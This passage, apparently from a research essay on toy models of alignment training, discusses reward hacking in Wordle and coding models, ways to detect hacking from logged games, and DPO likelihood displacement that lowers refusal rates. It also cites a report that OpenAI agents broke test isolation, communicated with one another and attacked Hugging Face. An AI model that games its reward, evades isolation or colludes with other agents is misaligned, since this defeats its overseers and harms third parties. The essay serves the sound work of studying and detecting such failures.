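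| 1 | Green worth twice yellow | Average | 0.05 | – | – |
| 2 | Green worth twice yellow | Average | 0.01 | – | – |
| 3 | Equal | Average | 0.01 | 0.575 → 0.665 | – |
| 4 | Yellow-heavy | Average | 0.01 | 0.575 → 0.680 | – |
| 5 | Green worth twice yellow | Sum | 0.01 | 0.575 → 0.635 | 0.269 → 0.308 |
| 6 | Yellow-heavy | Sum | 0.01 | 0.605 → 0.580 | 0.297 → 0.287 |
| 7 | Yellow-heavy | Sum | 0 | 0.605 → 0.605 | 0.297 → 0.278 |

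Runs 3 to 5 produced better Wordle players, apparently because exploiting the proxy earned little more reward than trying to win. With averaged rewards, the calculated advantage of exploiting it was only about 0.03 for the first proxy and 0.04 for the yellow-heavy one. Policies from later in the study support this explanation. Under the yellow-heavy proxy, a much stronger honest player averaged 0.516, nearly as much as the 0.527 averaged by the highest-scoring confirmed hacker.

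Summing the yellow-heavy rewards raised the advantage to about 1.2, because a player who exploited the proxy could collect 3.2 to 3.4 per game, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. Part of this increase is a change of scale, but the relative advantage also rose from about 9% to about 60%.

Under the starting policy, longer games already received higher rewards, averaging about 1.06 for two-guess games and 2.00 for six-guess games. The author concludes that run 6 can't have failed simply because the policy never sampled longer games with higher rewards. But 2.00 is no more than a fast solver receives. To get the full advantage of longer play, the policy also had to choose words that produced many yellow tiles, and it may rarely have sampled such games.

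Run 6 did seem to start hacking. Between groups 60 and 80, average game length reached 5.38 and then 6.00 guesses, and the reward rose from 2.21 to 2.75. By group 100, the end of the run, length had fallen to 3.75 and reward to 1.73. These lengths are all multiples of one eighth, and each training group was eight games with the same secret, so each figure probably describes a single group. A hard secret could produce six-guess games without any change in strategy, so variation between secrets might explain some or all of the apparent hacking.

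Removing the KL penalty in run 7 made no clear difference. In other settings, a KL penalty can prevent hacking but also limit gains in accuracy. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a coding model trained without regularisation hacked its tests 49.8% of the time under one system prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking but also held accuracy to within 3 points of the untrained model's.

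The second check may also have missed mild hacking in runs 6 and 7, because it measured the average reward per guess and these runs trained on the sum. In run 7 the policy won exactly as often as the starting policy, but its true score was 0.019 lower. This suggests that its wins probably came later, and longer games tend to collect more summed reward, but the drop could easily be noise. The summed yellow-heavy reward also had a correlation of −0.06 with winning, so it might not have passed the plausibility check.

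The runs were also short. Run 6 contained 800 games, and in Geodesic's three-action model, hacking overtakes honest work only long after honest work has become dominant. The seven failures show only that hacking didn't emerge within this amount of training, and it might emerge with more.

### When other language models learn to hack

Other experiments suggest that the honest starting policy was a large part of the reason. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a number puzzle and the program that tested their solution. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the files so that the test passed anyway. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

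Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to be cheats. Several of these models then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated 96% of the time. When they repeated the training without the cheats in the fine-tuning data, this model's cheating stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the cheats, so the fine-tuning data isn't the only factor.

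The Wordle policy learned only from honest examples. Replacing 1.2% of them (about 290) with examples of tile collecting and repeating run 6 would directly test whether the same thing happens there.

The Wordle policy happened to start out good at the honest strategy, but initial skill can also favour the wrong behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small text-based grid worlds, where the reward given to the model can differ from a hidden safety score. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' early skill at strategies that earned immediate reward, which the models settled into before discovering safer ones.

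### Hackers made by imitation

Reinforcement learning hadn't produced a hacker, so the starting policy was fine-tuned on the moves of a scripted teacher that collected tiles. The teacher used only the feedback available to any player and chose words with a high expected score under the yellow-heavy reward. It subtracted 0.3 from the value of any word that could be the secret, because guessing the secret ends the game.

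The first attempt fell just short of the required proxy reward. The teacher's choices between similar words were so random that the model learned to avoid winning but not to find yellow tiles. With a less random teacher, the model passed the second check. The author then made subtler hackers from teachers that collected tiles for the first few turns and then tried to win.

| Policy | Win rate | True score | Yellow-heavy reward |
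|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.390 |
| Collects tiles all game | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.521 |
| Same teacher, fewer examples | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.442 |
| Collects for 5 turns, then solves | 0.520 | 0.141 | 0.522 |
| Collects for 4.5 turns, then solves | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 |

The rows come from more than one evaluation, but the first and last use the same 200 secret words. For the 4.5-turn version, the teacher mixed the two strategies equally on the turn between collecting and solving.

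The 4.5-turn policy won more games than the starting policy, so a developer who tracked only wins would have promoted it. Its true score fell because its wins came later. If lost games score zero, the average score per win dropped from 0.46 to 0.32. Whether this policy counts as a hacker depends on how heavily the true score penalises slow wins. It would be an improvement if every win counted equally, but the post doesn't give the formula.

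### The result that disappeared

An earlier policy, which collected tiles for four turns, had also passed the second check. Its proxy reward rose to 0.547 and its win rate reached 0.767, but its true score was 0.051 below the starting policy's. The author then found that the weights hadn't been saved because the storage was almost full, so had to retrain the policy from the same recipe.

The original program used one random-number generator for both the secrets and the model's guesses. Policies that took different numbers of turns used up different amounts of random numbers, so they faced different secrets. By the time the recipe was repeated, the evaluation used a fixed list of secrets. The two repetitions changed the true score by −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the original result.

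Most of the original difference probably came from the starting policy, whose weights never changed. The reported figures imply that its true score dropped from 0.292 in the first comparison to 0.260 in the repetitions, while the four-turn policy's rose only from 0.241 to about 0.26. The probability of each guess was exact throughout, but whole games were still subject to sampling noise.

The author calls this a winner's curse, meaning that when many noisy attempts compete to pass a threshold, those that pass tend to have been lucky. The four-turn policy still counts as reward hacking under the broader definition, because its proxy reward rose a lot and its true score didn't improve.

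The 4.5-turn result is similarly uncertain. The policy's true score fell by 0.038, which is smaller than the difference that disappeared, and the post gives no confidence interval. The policy did worse than the starting policy on 35% of secrets and better on about 36%, so the average fell because the drops were larger than the gains. If lost games score zero, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 200 games would be at least 0.02, though using the same secrets for both may reduce it somewhat.

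The result has some indirect support, because it lies between the four-turn recipe's change of about zero and the five-turn recipe's fall of 0.119. The author also reproduced the 4.5-turn policy exactly by relaunching the same recipe, but an identical run doesn't show what would happen with a new seed.

### Why old games could not evaluate the hackers

Suppose a developer has records of an old policy's games and wants to predict a new policy's average reward without running it. *Importance weighting* does this by giving more weight to games that the new policy is more likely to play. A game's weight w is the product, over all its guesses, of

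probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the logging policy.

The estimate is the weighted average of the rewards. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that the basic version of this method is correct on average but can have very large or even infinite variance if the two policies differ too much.

The *effective sample size* measures how much usable data remains:

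ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If every game has the same weight, the effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of games. If one of 100 games has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, ESS is about 4. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) warns that a small ESS makes it hard to know how good the new policy is.

The Wordle logs contain 2,000 games played by the honest policy, with 15% random exploration so that every word had some chance of being chosen. A word that the honest policy would never choose still had a probability of about 0.15/156, or 0.001. The required effective sample size (ESS) was at least 5% of the logged games, or 100 games.

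This exploration isn't enough for a policy that often picks unusual words. Suppose the new policy gives a 15% probability at each turn to one word that appears in the logs only through exploration, and otherwise matches the logging policy. The expected effective sample size is then about 4% of the logged games after one guess, 0.2% after two, and almost zero after six.

| Policy | Actual proxy reward | Estimate from logs | ESS ÷ 2,000 | Guesses at exploration floor |
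|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training, changed settings | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Run 6 | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 | 2% |
| Degraded policy | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Improved honest player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Four-turn collector (withdrawn) | 0.563 | 0.504 | 0.00 | 12% |
| 4.5-turn collector | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 15% |
| All-game collector, fewer examples | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 16% |
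| All-game collector | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 15% |

An ESS of 0.00 after rounding means fewer than ten effective games. The estimate for the all-game collector matches its actual reward only by luck, and a developer with only the logs couldn't have known it was right.

A low ESS doesn't show that a policy is hacking, however. The improved honest player came from fine-tuning the starting policy on another 24,000 examples from the honest scripted player. Its true score more than doubled to 0.527, but it also failed the ESS test because it played so differently from the policy in the logs. The degraded policy passed, although it was worse than the starting policy on both the proxy and the true score. It came from sampling 12 games for each of 120 secrets and fine-tuning on the three per secret with the highest summed proxy reward.

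The same problem affects language-model training on samples from an older policy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, using answers sampled up to ten updates earlier. The ESS collapsed first, then the KL divergence rose sharply and accuracy dropped sharply. Long answers make this worse because every token adds another ratio to the product. If the squared ratio averages just 1.01 per token and the tokens are independent, the expected ESS for 500-token answers is 0.7% of the batch. To limit the problem, Huang and colleagues take smaller training steps when the ESS is low.

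### Distance or hacking?

To separate hacking from mere distance, the experiment compared the 4.5-turn collector with a benign policy whose importance weights had similar variance. The benign policy was an honestly trained policy with its sampling temperature changed to 0.8. Its true score was 0.347, compared with 0.256 for the honest policy that produced the logs.

None of the six log-based measures tested, including ESS and the largest weight, qualified as specific to hacking. To qualify, a measure had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy reward and true score than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. ESS came closest, but its correlation with the gap was 0.44 in absolute value and it needed 0.50. Even that figure is doubtful, because the estimated gap depends on the same unreliable weights.

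A measure that looks more promising is the share of a new policy's guesses at the *exploration floor*, meaning words that the logging policy would play almost only through random exploration. The share was at most 5% for the benign policies in the table, 12% for the degraded policy and 15% to 16% for the three confirmed hackers. The improved honest player differed greatly from the logging policy but still chose words that the logging policy might plausibly have played.

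The author treats this as a candidate signal of hacking, not a detector, and hasn't built a hacking policy that uses only familiar words or a benign policy that prefers unusual ones. The withdrawn four-turn policy complicates the pattern because its share was 12%, the same as the degraded policy's, although its true score hadn't fallen.

All the confirmed hackers also learned from versions of the same tile-collecting teacher, and the improved honest player learned from the same kind of teacher as the starting policy. The floor share may therefore reflect each teacher's vocabulary. Training a hacker on a different proxy, particularly one that rewards words the honest policy already tends to play, would help separate the two explanations.

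## What small output spaces leave out, and how to test whether a result carries over

The Wordle player could only name one of 156 words. A list this short makes exact measurement possible and lets training sample every output many times, whereas training may never sample some of a language model's most useful or harmful outputs. Many toy models also have no shared parameters, no second task, and no actions beyond those the designer included, and each of these omissions can change a conclusion.

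### Outputs that training never finds

When a policy learns from samples, training can't reward an output directly until the policy has produced it. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over 4,096 sequences and generates 1,000 samples per step. A given sequence appears in about 22% of steps (1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^1,000), and after 50 steps there is a 98% chance that every sequence has appeared. With the same number of samples per step, an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about once in a million steps, so a run of 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of producing it.

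In Sarr's baseline, the loss of entropy left the policy unable to reach better sequences, which suggests that keeping entropy high would help a stalled run. But in a space of a billion outputs, high entropy may achieve little unless something also guides the search, because even a uniform policy would almost never produce any particular output.

It also affects predictions about hacking. Under the exact gradient, Geodesic's policy eventually hacks from any starting point, because a hack contributes to every update even when its probability is tiny. With sampled updates, the policy can't be rewarded for a hack it never samples, so the absence of a hack from a short run (such as the seven Wordle runs) may only mean that the policy hasn't come across it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the same limit applies to language models, because reinforcement learning trains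 a model on its own samples, so it learns only from outputs to which the starting model already gives a non-negligible probability.

A large space doesn't always make discovery hard, though. Suppose an output depends on three unusual choices, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so all three occur together about once in a billion samples. If the reward gives partial credit for the first choice, training can start immediately, because about one sample per step contains it. Once that choice is common, the same applies to the second and then the third. Without partial credit, the policy has to make all three choices at once by luck. In a toy with 4,096 outputs that all start equally likely, the policy would find the output quickly with or without partial credit, so the difference wouldn't show up.

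A researcher can put the discovery problem back without lengthening the list by starting one of the 4,096 sequences at a probability of 10⁻⁹. The exact sums would still include that sequence, but sampled training would almost certainly miss it.

### Why preference training can lower the preferred answer

Shared parameters can even reverse the direction of an effect. The clearest example comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), the method by Rafailov and colleagues that trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For a preferred output y⁺ and a dispreferred output y⁻, DPO minimises

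−log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

In a tabular policy, log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) is simply θ(y⁺) − θ(y⁻), because both probabilities have the same normalising total. The loss therefore depends on only two logits. A gradient step on this pair raises θ(y⁺) by some amount s, lowers θ(y⁻) by the same amount and leaves all the others alone. If the other outputs have a combined probability of P, the new probability of y⁺ satisfies

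1/π_new(y⁺) = 1 + [π(y⁻)/π(y⁺)]·e^(−2s) + [P/π(y⁺)]·e^(−s).

Both exponentials shrink as s grows, so the probability of y⁺ rises whatever the size of the step. (With several pairs for the same prompt, a step on another pair can still lower it.)

This proof fails if outputs share parameters. For example, suppose a policy answers Yes 10% of the time, No 80% and Never 10%, and has a single adjustable number, h. Each word has a fixed score for how strongly it expresses agreement: +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Changing h multiplies each word's probability by exp(h × score), and the policy then rescales the results to sum to one. Training this policy to prefer No over Never raises h, because No has a higher score than Never. But raising h also makes Yes more likely relative to No, because Yes has the highest score.

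| h | Yes | No | Never | No ÷ Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 1 | 47% | 51% | 2% | 22 |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 0.2% | 59 |

The loss falls with each row of the table because the ratio of No to Never keeps rising, but the policy switches to the opposite answer. A tabular policy with the same final ratio would answer No 94% of the time.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues found this behaviour in pretrained language models and called it likelihood displacement. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with one token to show whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

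| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

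The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because it moved to other spellings of "yes". The harmful shifts came from pairs of words with similar meanings, as in the one-number example.

Razin and colleagues give a similar explanation. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, one for the token (its unembedding) and one for the text so far (the hidden embedding), and adding up the products. A DPO step pushes the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's unembedding and away from the dispreferred token's. When the two unembeddings are alike, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining difference may point more towards a third token's unembedding than towards the preferred token's.

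For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings of the two answers. They sorted a standard preference dataset by this score, took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from least to most similar, and trained on each separately. The preferred answers' log-probability rose on the least similar pairs and fell further as the pairs became more similar, in the order the score predicted. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested in earlier work, didn't predict the falls.

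The effect can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models wrote themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates instead.

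DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers towards zero is now a familiar problem, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both answers losing probability to outputs the model was already confident in, using a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a run in which the preferred answer's probability rises slowly and then declines, so a short experiment could miss the decline.

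The tabular prediction can fail even with very few outputs if they share a parameter. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that DPO's derivation assumes a tabular policy, and they construct a failure with only three responses. The responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, start out equally likely, and have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the preference data compares the first response with the third. Since the first is better, DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three.

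If the data contained only those comparisons, DPO would settle at θ = 1/β. At β = 1, the probability of the best response would fall from 33% to 9%, and the average reward from 2 to 1.85. A tabular policy trained on the same data would raise the average reward to 2.12. Standard reinforcement learning with the true reward would also avoid the drop in reward, even with the single shared parameter, because it could lower θ. The failure therefore needs both DPO and the shared parameter.

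Sarr's policy shares parameters between sequences, but it wasn't pretrained on language. Nothing in its setup would place two sequences close together because they mean similar things, so we can't expect it to reproduce the switch from No to Yes.

### Spread to other tasks

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that a language model that learned to hack its training tasks also became misaligned more widely. A toy model that only chooses from a list of sequences can show how a hack develops, but it can't show this wider misalignment because it has no other tasks to which the hack could spread.

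Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, study a related effect that doesn't involve reward hacking. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples makes it misaligned on a broad range of questions, though unevenly. They found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the evaluation prompts. The activity before fine-tuning also helped predict how badly the model would later do on particular questions. This suggests that the spread of misalignment depends partly on connections that already existed in the model, whereas an artificial toy has only the connections its designer gives it.

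A designer could add a second task and link it to the first, but would then have to choose the strength of the link. Suppose hacking starts at 1% on the first task, some other misbehaviour starts at 0.1% on the second, and training raises hacking to 99%, which multiplies its odds by about 9,800. If the whole change in the logit carries over to the second task, misbehaviour there rises to 91%. If a tenth of it carries over, misbehaviour rises to 0.25%. The toy can't predict which figure is closer to the truth, because its result depends on the link strength the designer chose.

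### Actions that nobody listed

When every output can be listed, the designer has considered every possible action, or at least has a table that scores it. Real agents can do things their designers never considered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test communicated with one another and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

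A longer list of outputs wouldn't solve this problem, because the designer would still need to know the true quality of each one. A language-model agent acts by writing text, so its possible outputs are finite in principle, and a designer could define them all. But the same command can be harmless on one computer and destructive on another, so its quality depends on surroundings that the designer may not know about. Finding no hacking in a toy model therefore means only that the policy used none of the hacks identified in its scoring table.

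### How something could happen and how it does happen

Scientists in other fields also learn from models they know to be false. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, the philosophers Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguish toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. For example, a model with only the Sun and one planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics. It ignores the other planets, but the theory specifies how to add them and how much they will change the orbit. A physicist can therefore use the simple model to explain how the planet actually moves.

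Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has no such theory behind it. Two groups live on a grid, and people move when fewer than about 30% of their neighbours belong to their own group. Segregated areas soon form, even though nobody wanted them. The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it doesn't show that this is why Chicago became segregated. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some stand-alone models are best understood as showing how something could happen.

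Most toy models of alignment training resemble Schelling's. No well-confirmed theory specifies how to add pretraining, shared parameters or a hundred thousand tokens to Sarr's judge and policy, or how much doing so would change the results. The toy model shows that a judge's scores can keep rising after true quality has stalled, even when no language is involved. The same pattern in a language model may have a different cause, as it did in Zhou's experiment.

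The gradient checks are closer to the planetary case, because probability theory applies to both a policy with two outputs and a language model. But the theory doesn't determine how much a wrong formula will harm a particular training run.

A toy model can also identify a tendency that is real but too weak to matter in language models. For example, language models may well favour whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours starts out more common, as Geodesic's policy does, but a KL penalty or a small difference in reward could still determine the outcome.

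### Which conclusions are likely to carry over

Counterexamples from toy models carry over best, because a single one refutes a general claim, as the gradient checks showed. However, they don't show how often the failure occurs in practice. Guarantees carry over much less reliably. The proof that a DPO step raises the preferred output's probability holds for tabular policies of every size, but in OLMo-1B the step lowers it.

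The direction of an effect carries over unless something the toy omits has a larger opposite effect. Under a fixed, flawed judge, true quality rose and then fell both in the toy with three answers and in the language models that Gao and colleagues trained. In the DPO example, the direction reversed, and a researcher could not have predicted this from the tabular calculation. A direction found in a toy therefore needs a separate check for each feature the toy leaves out.

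Rankings of interventions are more fragile, because they depend on the sizes of the effects as well as their directions. In Sarr's results, slower judge updates beat a frozen judge by 0.30, but periodic resets beat an ensemble by only 0.02. A small change in the setup, or even new seeds, could swap the second pair. But a ranking that does carry over is strong evidence, because a language model study that repeated all seven of Sarr's conditions would have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of reproducing the full order by luck.

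Rates and thresholds carry over worst. Training rounds have no standard length, so the number of rounds before a stall can't be compared directly. The best β in Gans's three-answer example, 0.035, would double if all the rewards doubled. Some of these numbers become comparable once the units cancel. The difference between two outputs' rewards, divided by β, determines how far a KL-penalised optimum shifts the odds between them, whatever the size of the model. An output's probability multiplied by the number of samples per step gives its expected number of appearances per step, which also means the same thing in a toy model and a language model.

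### A toy relation tested in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues provide an unusually complete example of moving between toy models and language models. They studied why models forget old skills when they learn new ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When both training methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had barely affected the old skills, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, had damaged them.

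Finding the cause of the forgetting required many repeated runs, and reinforcement learning on language models is expensive and hard to run to convergence, so the researchers built a toy version with a three-layer image classifier. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even label from 0 to 8 counted as correct, so many policies could score perfectly. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Because there were only ten possible labels, they could compute the KL divergence on each image exactly.

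Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for KL(π‖π_ref) and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the network's weights had moved.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy model to run a test that would be impractical with open-ended text. They found the set of correct labels closest to the starting network in KL divergence, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on them. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that distance from the starting policy matters more than the choice of training method.

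The relation carried over to the language models, but the same kind of curve left 29% of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.71), up from 4% in the toy model. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. They note that the errors around the curve average zero, but that is weak evidence because it is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term. Estimating the KL divergence from more samples would be a better test. If noise is responsible, R² should rise, and if it doesn't, something absent from the toy model also affects forgetting.

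Shenfeld and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less secure than the relation they measured. They model policy-gradient training as a series of projections and prove that it ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting one. That policy keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of correct answers, whereas under the plain softmax gradient, as shown earlier, the likelier correct answer displaces the others. The update rule determines which outcome describes a language model. They also say the relation is untested at the scale of the largest models.

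### The case for toy models

When a toy model and a language model give different results, the language-model result isn't necessarily right, because large experiments often have very few runs. If two training methods are equally good and each gets three runs, all three runs of the first will score higher than all three of the second 5% of the time. With one run each, the first will score higher half the time. A researcher can train a toy model with 4,096 outputs hundreds of times.

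Researchers also can't be certain of the true quality of a language model's answers unless a program can check them. Without such a check, they have to rely on a substitute such as a reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. In a toy model, the researcher defines quality and can tell for certain whether it rose or fell, though the definition may be unrealistic.

Training a language model also combines many possible causes of an effect, and researchers can't tell which ones matter from a large run where all of them are present. For example, other researchers had earlier attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or several output tokens, and to the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues then found it when training on one prompt with one-token answers, so it doesn't require several examples or output tokens. It also appeared in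 models that skipped the fine-tuning stage.

For example, the two-output calculation showed whether the k1 loss acts as a penalty, which couldn't be determined from the loss's mixed results in language models.

Sarr argues that a failure that still occurs in such a small setting deserves attention as a problem of system design rather than as noise specific to large models. That is a fair reason to look for the failure elsewhere, but it doesn't justify adopting a remedy, because a large model may fail in the same way for other reasons that the remedy doesn't address.

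### Testing a toy result in stages

Going straight from a toy model to a full training run is a weak test because so much changes at once that a failed prediction is hard to interpret. It is better to change one feature at a time and stop to investigate when the result disappears. Sarr's finding that slower judge updates raise quality is a good candidate for this approach, since none of the language-model studies described earlier tested it.

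1. **Change the size of the space.** Six tokens instead of four give 262,144 sequences, which a computer can still list. At 1,000 samples per step, an evenly spread policy would produce a given sequence in about 0.4% of steps instead of 22%. If slower updates stop helping, the original result probably depended on easy discovery. Changing the number of samples per step in the original space would help to confirm this.

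2. **Change the quality function.** One version could add up a value for each token, while another could reward only certain combinations. It would be better still to generate dozens of random functions of each type. Extra seeds on a single function only measure how reliably training works on that function.

3. **Change how outputs share parameters.** A tabular policy, a GRU and a small transformer can all start from the same 4,096 probabilities. If the benefit appears only in the networks, it depends on shared parameters, and a pretrained model could behave differently again. Geodesic proposes a similar check on its own model, to find out whether a different parameterisation could make the policy settle permanently on a worse action. It also suggests adding more actions and several tasks.

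4. **Use a pretrained model with short outputs.** The policy could answer with a single token, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. The researcher would fix a table of true quality for those answers, hide it from a separate judge, and compare frequent, slow and no judge updates over many seeds. This adds the connections that pretraining creates while keeping the measurements exact.

5. **Write down the prediction before the large run.** For example: on maths problems with checkable answers, a judge that updates once for every ten policy updates will produce a more accurate policy than either a frozen judge or one that updates every time. The researcher should also specify the number of seeds, the length of training and the smallest difference that would count.

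If the three schedules are equally good, this prediction has a one-in-three chance of coming true, so a single success would be weak evidence. Predicting the order of all three schedules reduces that chance to one in six. Adding a prediction about the judge would make the test harder to pass by luck and also test the proposed cause. If slower updates work by limiting drift, the slowly updated judge should separate the policy's correct and incorrect answers better than the frequently updated one, and this difference should appear before the gap in accuracy.

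The spread between runs is also worth predicting. Geodesic suggests training a language model repeatedly from the same starting point and checking how far the first few batches determine the final behaviour. A toy model can predict that some runs will hack and others won't, even when the average over all runs looks safe. A study with only one large run couldn't test that prediction.
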